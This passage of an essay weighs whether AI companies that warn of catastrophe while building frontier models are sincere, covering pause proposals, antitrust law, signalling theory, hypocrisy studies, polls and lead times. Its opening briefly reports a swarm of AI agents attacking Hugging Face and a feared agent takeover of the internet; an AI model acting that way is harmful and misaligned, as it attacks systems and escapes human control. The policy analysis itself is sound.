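By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned systems might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

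1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

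Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Trazzi had asked DeepMind for a conditional halt, so even full agreement to Amodei's plan would not give the hunger strikers what they wanted.

Altman, one of several rivals who endorsed the essay, said OpenAI also intended to adopt independent evaluators, according to The New Indian Express. President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and suggested that doubts about AI could help China. His reply was a serious setback for the second and third steps, which need governments. The clearest progress since then has been on outside scrutiny, through OpenAI's promise and a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and auditors, which six companies signed in late September. Neither limits how fast a company may improve its models. In November, Amodei turned to principles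 for legislation but still rejected a pause.

### Promises that may never fall due

A company that promises to stop when every rival stops may never have to do anything, so an insincere company could make the promise as easily as a sincere one. Wright made a similar complaint about Anthropic's June essay, which offered little beyond a plan to look into how a pause could work. "Surely this isn't the first time it's occurred to you," he said of the company, by then five years old, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*.

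A developer can make its promise to stop more meaningful by requiring fewer other companies to stop too. One that would stop if OpenAI and Google did is much more likely to have to keep its word than one that is waiting for every company in the West and China. A company further behind might catch up, but the developer could set a time limit, or resume if that company came too close. Amodei's second step partly takes this approach, because companies in democratic countries could begin without China.

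Critics also asked why companies needed anyone's help to slow down. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed this among the reactions to the employees' letter, and David Sacks made a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic in September. He argued that both companies could slow down without permission because they were at the frontier, and said he would support them if their unreleased models were truly frightening. Either company could slow its own work, but a developer in the assurance game has good reason to want its rivals' commitment first, and American law makes that commitment hard to get.

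### Antitrust law

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action might deter laboratories from working together on safety even when this was plainly beneficial. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn price-fixing and limits on output without weighing their benefits. A joint pause is the hardest case because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

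A safety motive might not save such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites the case of an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. A court might be more lenient towards a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

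Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it, and others then pause work on similar models. Letting each company decide for itself carries little legal risk but gives little assurance that companies will pause. A formal agreement gives more assurance and carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead concludes that the features that make a pause believable, such as commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove an illegal agreement.

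He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could issue clearer guidance. A statute requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability would largely remove the problem, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring, though he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. It is therefore reasonable for a company to ask the federal government for help, and a company that cites antitrust law as an obstacle should be lobbying for the exemption or statute that would remove it.

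### Checking that rivals have stopped

Verification would be difficult even if the law allowed a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control." Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but its chips can switch from serving customers to training a stronger model within a day. Researchers can also discover better training methods without an enormous data centre, and verifying that nobody is working on such methods would be even harder.

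Embedded evaluators would help, since people who work inside a company can see what it is training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The security researcher Gary McGraw dismissed the idea, comparing it to asking cult members to report objectively on their own cult. He said regulators should make companies disclose their training data and tests instead. His worry about independence is fair, but it is a reason to choose and pay the evaluators carefully. A bigger limitation is that an evaluator at Anthropic can't report on what a laboratory in Beijing is doing.

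### Too little, or too much power

Some people who fear extinction think a slowdown would leave most of the danger in place. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects several of their replies to Hassabis's July proposal. Nate Soares was disappointed that the proposed standards body would test whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are." Aaron Scher doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and wanted a long-term international treaty to stop the creation of superintelligence. Connor Leahy also wanted a prohibition, and objected to giving the industry regulatory power.

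Their disagreement with Amodei is largely about what extra time would achieve. He thinks another year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because studying the models of that time for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are good enough to learn from. If he is wrong, and researchers are decades from knowing how to control a superintelligence, a two-year delay would postpone the catastrophe by about two years but not prevent it.

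Other critics fear whoever would enforce a joint stop or slowdown. A November 2026 opinion piece in Dossier attacked an international agreement proposed by Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As the piece describes it, the agreement would move AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. The writer calls this "complete tyranny" and would rather spread power through open-weight models.

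The language is overheated, but the assurance game shows why a lasting halt would need some such powers. Two developers who both fear doom, and can see that the other has stopped, have no reason to cheat. A third that puts the chance of doom at 1% may still be in the prisoner's dilemma, in which case it would race even if the other two had stopped. Somebody would have to prevent that. Governments could do so by watching a handful of companies if only those companies could afford to train a dangerous model. They would have to watch far more people if training became cheap, or if anyone could download a model strong enough to build on.

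## What building can show about belief

The objection works like a medical test for insincerity, in which a developer tests positive if it warns of catastrophe and keeps building. The test can give a false positive for a developer that believes its warnings, or a false negative for one that doesn't.

### How often the test would be wrong

Bayes' rule gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an example with illustrative numbers, an observer starts out thinking that a developer is as likely to be sincere as not. She thinks that 99% of insincere developers would keep building, and that 80% of sincere ones would, since many of those would expect careless rivals to carry on if they stopped. Out of 200 developers, half of them sincere, 80 sincere and 99 insincere ones would build. Seeing a developer build should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it is sincere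 from 50% to about 45% (80 out of 179). Only 21 would stop, 20 of them sincere, so seeing a developer stop should raise her estimate to about 95%.

The table shows how the answer changes with her view of sincere developers, if 99% of insincere ones would still build.

| Share of sincere developers that would keep building | Chance of sincerity after she sees one build | Chance of sincerity after she sees one stop |
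|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 99% |

If 80 of 100 sincere developers would build, building is very weak evidence of insincerity, and a critic who relied on it would wrongly condemn those 80. If only ten would build, it is strong evidence, and the critic would wrongly condemn only those ten. The developer has done the same thing in both cases, so people who argue about its sincerity are really arguing about how likely a sincere developer is to build.

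How much building shows about a developer's beliefs depends partly on what the developer has said. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, whoever builds it, has hardly any reason to build it, so building would be strong evidence of insincerity in a person who talked like Yudkowsky. Amodei gives much lower odds of catastrophe and thinks careful work can reduce them, so he could more plausibly build and still be sincere. Oddly, this means a developer can make itself less vulnerable to the objection by toning down its warnings.

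Jacob Coxon said Anthropic's staff fear AI but build it because they trust nobody else to. This is some evidence about what share of AI developers fear what they build, though he didn't count them. If he is right, building AI while fearing it isn't rare.

The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting point. With the 80% figure, an admirer who starts at 90% ends at 88%, while a cynic who starts at 10% ends at 8%. They can watch the same company for years and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

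A developer's later models add little evidence about its sincerity, because its decisions to build them are not independent. A sincere developer that built its first model because rivals would carry on without it probably has the same reason to build the fifth. If the observer treated five releases as independent and applied the 80% figure each time, her estimate would drop from 50% to 26%, which is too far.

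On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Soares and Yudkowsky say that people who really understood the threat didn't start AI companies, and that the founders had convinced themselves that everything would be fine. If so, founding a frontier company was strong evidence that the founder didn't deeply believe in the danger. Continuing to run one is much weaker evidence, because most people who would have shut down a company over the danger never founded one.

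### Cheap talk

A developer's warnings are largely cheap talk, economists' term for statements a speaker can make without penalty, whether they are true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still inform listeners, but that it informs them less as the speaker's interests diverge from theirs.

Suppose the risk from AI could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the true figure. The public wants a level of caution equal to the risk. The developer wants 10 points more, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals. It can't credibly announce an exact figure, because the public knows it would exaggerate. At most, it can say "low" if the risk is below 30% and "high" if it is above. The public responds with caution equal to the average risk in each range, 15 points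 for "low" and 65 for "high". The cutoff is 30% because at that risk the developer wants 40 points, halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. If it wanted 25 points or more of extra caution, the public could learn nothing from what it said.

The direction of the bias matters as well as its size. A developer that wanted 10 points *less* caution than the facts justify would say "high" only if the risk was above 70%, and the public should respond with 85 points of caution. The same word should therefore worry people more when it comes from a company that would prefer them to be calm. A company's warnings are better evidence if they mostly drive away customers and invite regulation than if they raise its share price.

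CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, says policymakers can also send credible signals by making pledges that would hurt them politically, financially or in reputation if they backed down. Warnings about AI usually contain no such pledge. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how hard it is to signal good intentions without doing what the signal implies, and how the signal's meaning changes as people respond to incentives. It is easy to sign a statement about extinction and change nothing. If talented recruits began to favour employers who worry about extinction, employers who didn't worry would have a reason to sign too.

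### Costly signals and who can afford them

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than words. In his example, an employer can't tell which applicants are productive. Productive applicants are worth 2 to the employer and the others 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but productive people need half as much effort to get it. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for a productive applicant and 1.5 for an unproductive one. Since the education raises pay by 1, only productive applicants get it, and the employer can identify them by their diplomas.

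An act is credible evidence of a quality only if it is too expensive for people who lack the quality and still worthwhile for those who have it. Expense alone is not enough, because if education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would study and the diploma would not distinguish between them.

A halt by the leading developer could meet this condition. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. If it sincerely feared catastrophe and thought stopping would help, it would expect a safer world in return. A developer that didn't believe in the danger would expect only the losses, so it would rarely stop.

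A laggard that offers to stop if everyone else does would gain from the halt even if it thought the danger was nonsense, because the halt would hold back the companies ahead of it and might give it time to catch up. Suppose 90% of sincere laggards and 80% of insincere ones would make the offer. Hearing it should raise an observer's estimate that the laggard is sincere from 50% to only 53%. The halt that critics demand from a leader would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, which is also why they are less likely to get it.

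Elon Musk's conduct in 2023 shows the difficulty. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced xAI publicly in July. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model but left a new company free to train models up to GPT-4's level, so someone in Musk's position who didn't believe the warnings would also have been glad to sign.

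Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade and had called it "far more dangerous than nukes," so he may have signed the letter out of fear. He would also have had reason to sign if he only wanted time for his own company to catch up, so his signature is very weak evidence of his motive. Yoshua Bengio's signature on the same letter is easier to interpret because he had no company that needed to catch up, though he too risked little by signing.

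### What a choice reveals

Critics who say "watch what they do, not what they say" rely on something like revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 as a way to study consumers without asking about their feelings. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples. Samuelson could draw this conclusion because he took her budget and the prices as known and she knew what she was buying.

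Choices under uncertainty are harder to interpret. A woman who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, but she may instead expect rain and not mind getting wet, or she may have lost her umbrella. Her choice depends on her beliefs, her aims and her options, so an observer has to know two of them to infer the third.

The same is true of a developer. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it keeps building, *q* its estimate if it stops, *D* how bad it considers a catastrophe, and *V* the value it puts on everything else it gets from building, including money, status and medical progress. It will build if

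*V* > (*p* − *q*)*D*.

Building shows only that this inequality holds. Critics infer a low *p*, which would make it hold. But a developer that puts *p* at 25% will also build if it thinks *q* is 25%, because then its exit would not change the risk. It may build even when *p* is well above *q*, if *V* is large enough or *D* small enough.

For some people in the industry, *D* may be small. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts a quarrel in which Musk said that machines would destroy humanity, and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. The Obsolete Newsletter cites several independent sources for the view that Page thinks AI could kill everyone but doesn't seem to mind. If they are right, Page could sincerely believe that AI might wipe out humanity and still want to build it as fast as possible.

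Musk has described a more personal aim. In June 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had partly reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone who wants to witness the outcome even if it is catastrophic gets a large *V* from taking part. A critic may find that aim appalling, but a fault in his aims isn't evidence about whether he believes in the danger.

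Options also change over time. Soares and Yudkowsky recall that in 2015, people who said seriously that superintelligence would destroy the world got puzzled looks and little sympathy. A founder who talked about both danger and great companies sounded visionary, whereas one who called the danger unacceptable sounded strange. This makes the founders' early choices easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why they continued after parliaments and television news began discussing extinction.

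Some researchers say they must build because China would otherwise build first, which would be worse. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that anyone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. Proposing a treaty is in one respect a better test of belief than building, because a company can do it without giving up its lead. A sincere developer therefore has few excuses for not proposing one, but an insincere developer could propose one just as easily, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

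### Between sincerity and lying

The calculations above divide developers into sincere and insincere, but a person can hold a belief for bad reasons, or hold it without it much affecting his behaviour. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can find justifications that seem reasonable to them. People who reason this way aren't lying, because they have convinced themselves.

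Some scientists have convinced themselves that a harmful substance was safe, and have risked or damaged their own health as a result. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, who smoked and disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Their exposure suggests that they believed what they said, since people who only pretend that something is harmless usually avoid it.

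Unlike Fisher and Midgley, who denied the danger, several heads of AI companies announce it. If motivated reasoning affects them, it probably affects their estimates of how careful they are, how careless their rivals are, and how much good they do by staying. Those estimates are both convenient and hard to check. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the 20% risk estimates that people quote in AI to the estimate of a contractor who has never built a bridge. He puts the chance of any setback at 20%, while engineers write to him about specific problems with the retaining walls. He may sincerely believe his estimate, but nobody should rely on it.

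A belief may also fail to guide action. Soares and Yudkowsky think that what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they actually expect to happen to them can differ. They find what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood" in Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world and great companies, since somebody who expected his friends to die would sound more upset. This is suggestive, but tone is weak evidence, because doctors and soldiers joke about death without doubting that it happens.

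The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to think that "does he believe it?" may have no yes-or-no answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he describes Juliet, a professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a whole pattern of dispositions to speak, feel and act. Juliet has only part of the pattern, so it is wrong to say simply that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. An executive who argues well for a 20% chance of extinction, but sleeps soundly and saves for his grandchildren's education, could be in the same position.

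Companies are a further complication because the people in them disagree. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, while his chief executive was telling an interviewer that he wasn't worried about human-level AI arriving soon. Treating either man's opinion as Microsoft's would be arbitrary.

Even voting doesn't always produce a company opinion that matches what the company does. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). For example, three directors might all agree that their company should stop if the danger is serious and stopping would reduce it.

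| | Is the danger serious? | Would stopping reduce it? | Should the company stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the danger is serious, and two think stopping would help, but the board votes two to one to carry on. An outsider who knew about the first two majorities would accuse the company of hypocrisy, even though every director voted according to their beliefs.

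### How people judge hypocrites

Psychologists have studied how audiences react when someone's conduct doesn't match their advice. These experiments can show what observers conclude and how much blaming the speaker leads them to discount the message, but not whether the speaker is sincere.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) propose that people dislike hypocrites because they send a false signal. On this theory, a cheater who condemns cheating implies that she doesn't cheat, and gains a reputation she hasn't earned. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five online studies behind the claim.

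In the first study, 619 people read four stories, about an athlete taking drugs, a student cheating in a chemistry exam, an employee missing a team's deadline and a hiker being unfaithful. Sometimes the character they were judging condemned the behaviour, and sometimes another person did. Condemning it made the character seem more trustworthy and likeable, but only if readers were not told how the character behaved. The second study found that condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that." In the third, people thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally and condemned doing so than of someone who did it and denied it.

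The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. Its "honest hypocrites" condemned a practice but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Readers judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last study, readers were not as lenient towards hypocrites who confessed to a different but equally serious fault, so candour alone wasn't enough and the confession had to correct the false signal sent by the condemnation.

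On this evidence, audiences should judge a developer fairly mildly if it says "this technology is dangerous, and we are building it", because nobody can claim that it concealed the building. But developers usually go further and say that building is right if careful people do it. Research on nuance suggests that audiences may like this less. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Huppert and colleagues found in 2023 that admitting to a nuanced moral position has even worse social consequences than hypocrisy. Their study concerned honesty, and the nuanced position was that lying is sometimes acceptable. Anthropic's position is closer to that of Huppert's speaker, who defends some instances of the act, than to that of Jordan's honest hypocrite, who still calls the act wrong.

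Condemning others can also earn more trust than it deserves. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan discuss earlier research arguing that audiences see people who enforce a norm as more sincere than people who don't, even though the enforcers are more likely to have broken it in private. A laboratory that criticises its rivals' carelessness might benefit from this illusion, at least until someone inspects its own practices.

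### Climate researchers and their electricity bills

Climate research offers a closer parallel, because the speaker both warns of a danger to everybody and contributes to it. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published a study in which Americans read about a fictional climate researcher who gives a talk advising people to fly less and use less energy at home. Some readers learned that the researcher had a large carbon footprint, and others that it was small. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) puts the number of participants at about 3,000, while Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* reports that about 5,000 people took the survey. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher who used little energy at home scored 0.55 and one who used a lot scored 0.00. Readers were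 more forgiving about flights. Buying carbon offsets partly restored a researcher's standing.

A follow-up study, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), tested whether the damage extended to support for the researcher's policies. It recruited 3,646 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each read about a male researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked about his home, the researcher described either a modest, efficient one or a large one with a high energy bill. His credibility averaged 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one.

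The audience's opinion of the wasteful researcher fell sharply, but support for his policies fell much less. On a five-point scale, support for five of the policies was about 0.2 points lower when he proposed them. For renewable energy the difference was only 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Even the fall in credibility should not be treated entirely as lost trust. One of the six statements on the scale was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and readers who disagreed with it for the wasteful researcher had understood the story. A complete reversal on that statement alone would lower the score by 0.33, three quarters of the difference that the study found. The other answers probably moved too, because answers to the six statements tended to rise and fall together.

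Attari and colleagues also report that people who found the researcher credible were far more likely to support his policy. Among those who gave him the lowest scores, 26 of 34 opposed a carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who gave him the highest scores supported it. This doesn't show that credibility changed their minds. The survey asked about the policy first, and people who already disliked carbon taxes may have rated him less credible because he proposed one. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* suggests that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy when they want to reject an unwelcome message. If that is also true of AI, some people find the companies hypocritical because they would rather not think about extinction.

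A second experiment, with 1,772 participants, looked at researchers who had cut their home energy use. One had moved to a smaller house, insulated it and installed solar panels. Another had only installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. Both regained about as much credibility as a researcher with a low footprint had. This is encouraging for researchers who change their habits. But if audiences respond to AI developers in the same way, a company could win back most of its credibility with similarly small changes, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that public opinion will keep companies honest.

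The results carry over to companies only roughly. A climate researcher's house makes no measurable difference to the climate, while a frontier developer may be one of a handful of organisations creating the risk it describes, so people have better grounds to object to the developer. A developer also stands to make billions from the activity, which the fictional researcher didn't. But Attari and colleagues think many people excuse a researcher's flights as part of the job, and a developer that can persuade the public that safety research requires frontier models might be excused in the same way. The participants were also more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. They answered straight after reading a story, and nobody checked whether they still held the same views a month later or acted on them.

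### How the public receives the companies' warnings

The nearest evidence about AI itself comes from polls taken in September 2026, after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for slower progress. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and that some commentators still suspected Coxon of marketing. The poll covered six countries, and Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the public considered researchers' warnings authentic. That finding concerns researchers rather than companies, and people may well believe an employee who resigns more readily than an employer who stays in business.

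The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Most had followed the news that the companies themselves were calling for a slowdown, so they didn't distrust the companies because they were unaware of those calls.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must therefore have held both opinions. These people hadn't concluded that the danger was imaginary, which is the only one of the objection's four possible conclusions that would be a fallacy.

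The polls can't show how much of the distrust comes from companies building AI while warning about it. That would require an experiment in which some people read a warning from a company that had stopped building AI and others read the same warning from one that hadn't. Amodei denies that executives' warnings have turned the public against AI, and blames the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, thinks the warnings are part of the problem. She notes that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flying or maintenance work in advertisements, because passengers might think of a crash. She argues that Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk looks like diligence to engineers, investors and corporate buyers, but makes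 the general public think of the industry as unsafe. If she is right, the same warning can help a company win corporate customers and frighten the public, which makes it hard to say whether issuing it hurts the company.

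## Whether one developer's exit would change the outcome

If one developer stops, its rivals can continue, so its exit first affects when somebody reaches the next level of capability. The difference could be weeks or years, depending on how close the rivals are and how the exit affects them.

### How far ahead the leaders are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimates from November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

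Recent changes in the lead fit his first estimate. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks.

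According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The open-weight gap matters because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

These estimates depend on what people measure. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, therefore adds about two months to the American lead. A developer's own tests can make the gap look smaller. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself.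 K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Each month of a developer's lead also represents more progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a three-month lead covers about as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2025.

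### What followers take from the leader

If Chinese companies are seven months behind, they might take longer than seven months to catch up after the Americans stopped, because some of their progress comes from the Americans. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. It can also reuse methods that the leader has shown to work, and buy training material for much less a few months after the leader did.

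American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. If so, Chinese developers would fall further behind without American models to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage.

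In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy the model, and it later accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million. Anthropic says it has since cut the data that companies can collect this way by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around its defences. But if Anthropic closed, Chinese companies could still copy OpenAI's and Google's models. So the claim that rivals would carry on regardless is more convincing if one American company leaves than if they all do.

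American officials still worry about using up any of the national lead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should keep their lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. One company's exit should worry American officials less than a national slowdown, because another American company is usually only a few months behind.

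### Staff, chips and money

OpenAI came close to collapse in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. Altman returned within days, so they didn't have to leave. If they had left, OpenAI would have been ruined, but most of its expertise would have moved to Microsoft. People who left a company because they feared its work might choose differently. But many of Anthropic's staff think somebody careful has to build AI, and some of them would presumably look for another place to build it.

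If Anthropic shut down, other companies would certainly use the chips it runs on. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which would have no reason to leave it idle, and Google builds frontier models itself. It is harder to predict what investors would do. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, and investors who got some of that back could put it into OpenAI. They could also decide that the whole industry was a bad investment if a company worth more than a trillion dollars had closed out of fear.

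Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and *t* months from some dangerous capability. If A closes, and B hires enough of its staff and rents enough of its chips to work 10% faster, B's remaining *t* + 3 months of work will take (*t* + 3)/1.1 months. That is longer than *t* only if *t* is less than 30, so A's exit delays the capability if it was less than two and a half years away and brings it forward if it was further off. If B works 25% faster, the turning point is 12 months. If B slows down because A is no longer competing for customers, the exit delays the capability however far away it was.

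The far end of Amodei's range for a destructive swarm of AI agents is 12 months away. With a 10% speed-up, A's exit would delay a danger that far off by about seven weeks. That is a real gain if defenders can use the time, but it is far less than most people mean when they ask a company to prevent extinction.

Smaller acts of restraint may achieve even less. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. A shorter pause can have a larger effect if it interrupts the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new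 frontier model to make later ones more capable. If that rule lasted throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

### Whether careful companies sped up the race

The strongest evidence that safety-minded people accelerated AI predates Anthropic. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao describes how Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that the company should make its language models larger as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because getting ahead would give it time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to move more gradually. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large-scale.

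After OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same, with little success until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Google's leaders then declared a "code red." Hao concludes that no other company or group of investors, even in Silicon Valley, would have spent as much as OpenAI did on larger models before ChatGPT showed that they could make money. In her account, OpenAI both moved first and persuaded everyone else to follow.

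Anthropic may have unintentionally sped up ChatGPT's release while it was still keeping the first Claude off the market. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. A company that holds back a product can still hurry its rivals if they know the product exists.

The defence is that somebody else would soon have released a product like ChatGPT. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all the models mentioned here, in 2017. DeepMind trained a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2021, and Google trained one with 540 billion in 2022. Both were larger than GPT-3 and came before ChatGPT. GPT-3 may well have inspired them, so they don't show that Google would have built such models without its example, but they make it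 hard to believe that a product like ChatGPT was still many years away at the end of 2022.

Measurements of progress don't settle the question either. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, that autumn. The change also came two months after Claude 3 Opus took the lead, which would be consistent with a strong new competitor making other developers hurry. Reasoning models are the simpler explanation, although competition may have helped bring them to market.

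The replaceability argument is stronger now than it was in 2019. Very few organisations were then willing to spend heavily on larger language models, so Amodei's decision to press ahead probably made a real difference. By 2026 several companies were within months of one another and all had enormous budgets. One of them could leave without changing much, partly because the early leaders had shown the others what to build. So someone can think Anthropic's founders were wrong to enter the race and still doubt that leaving now would help.

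### Whether rivals copy safety practices

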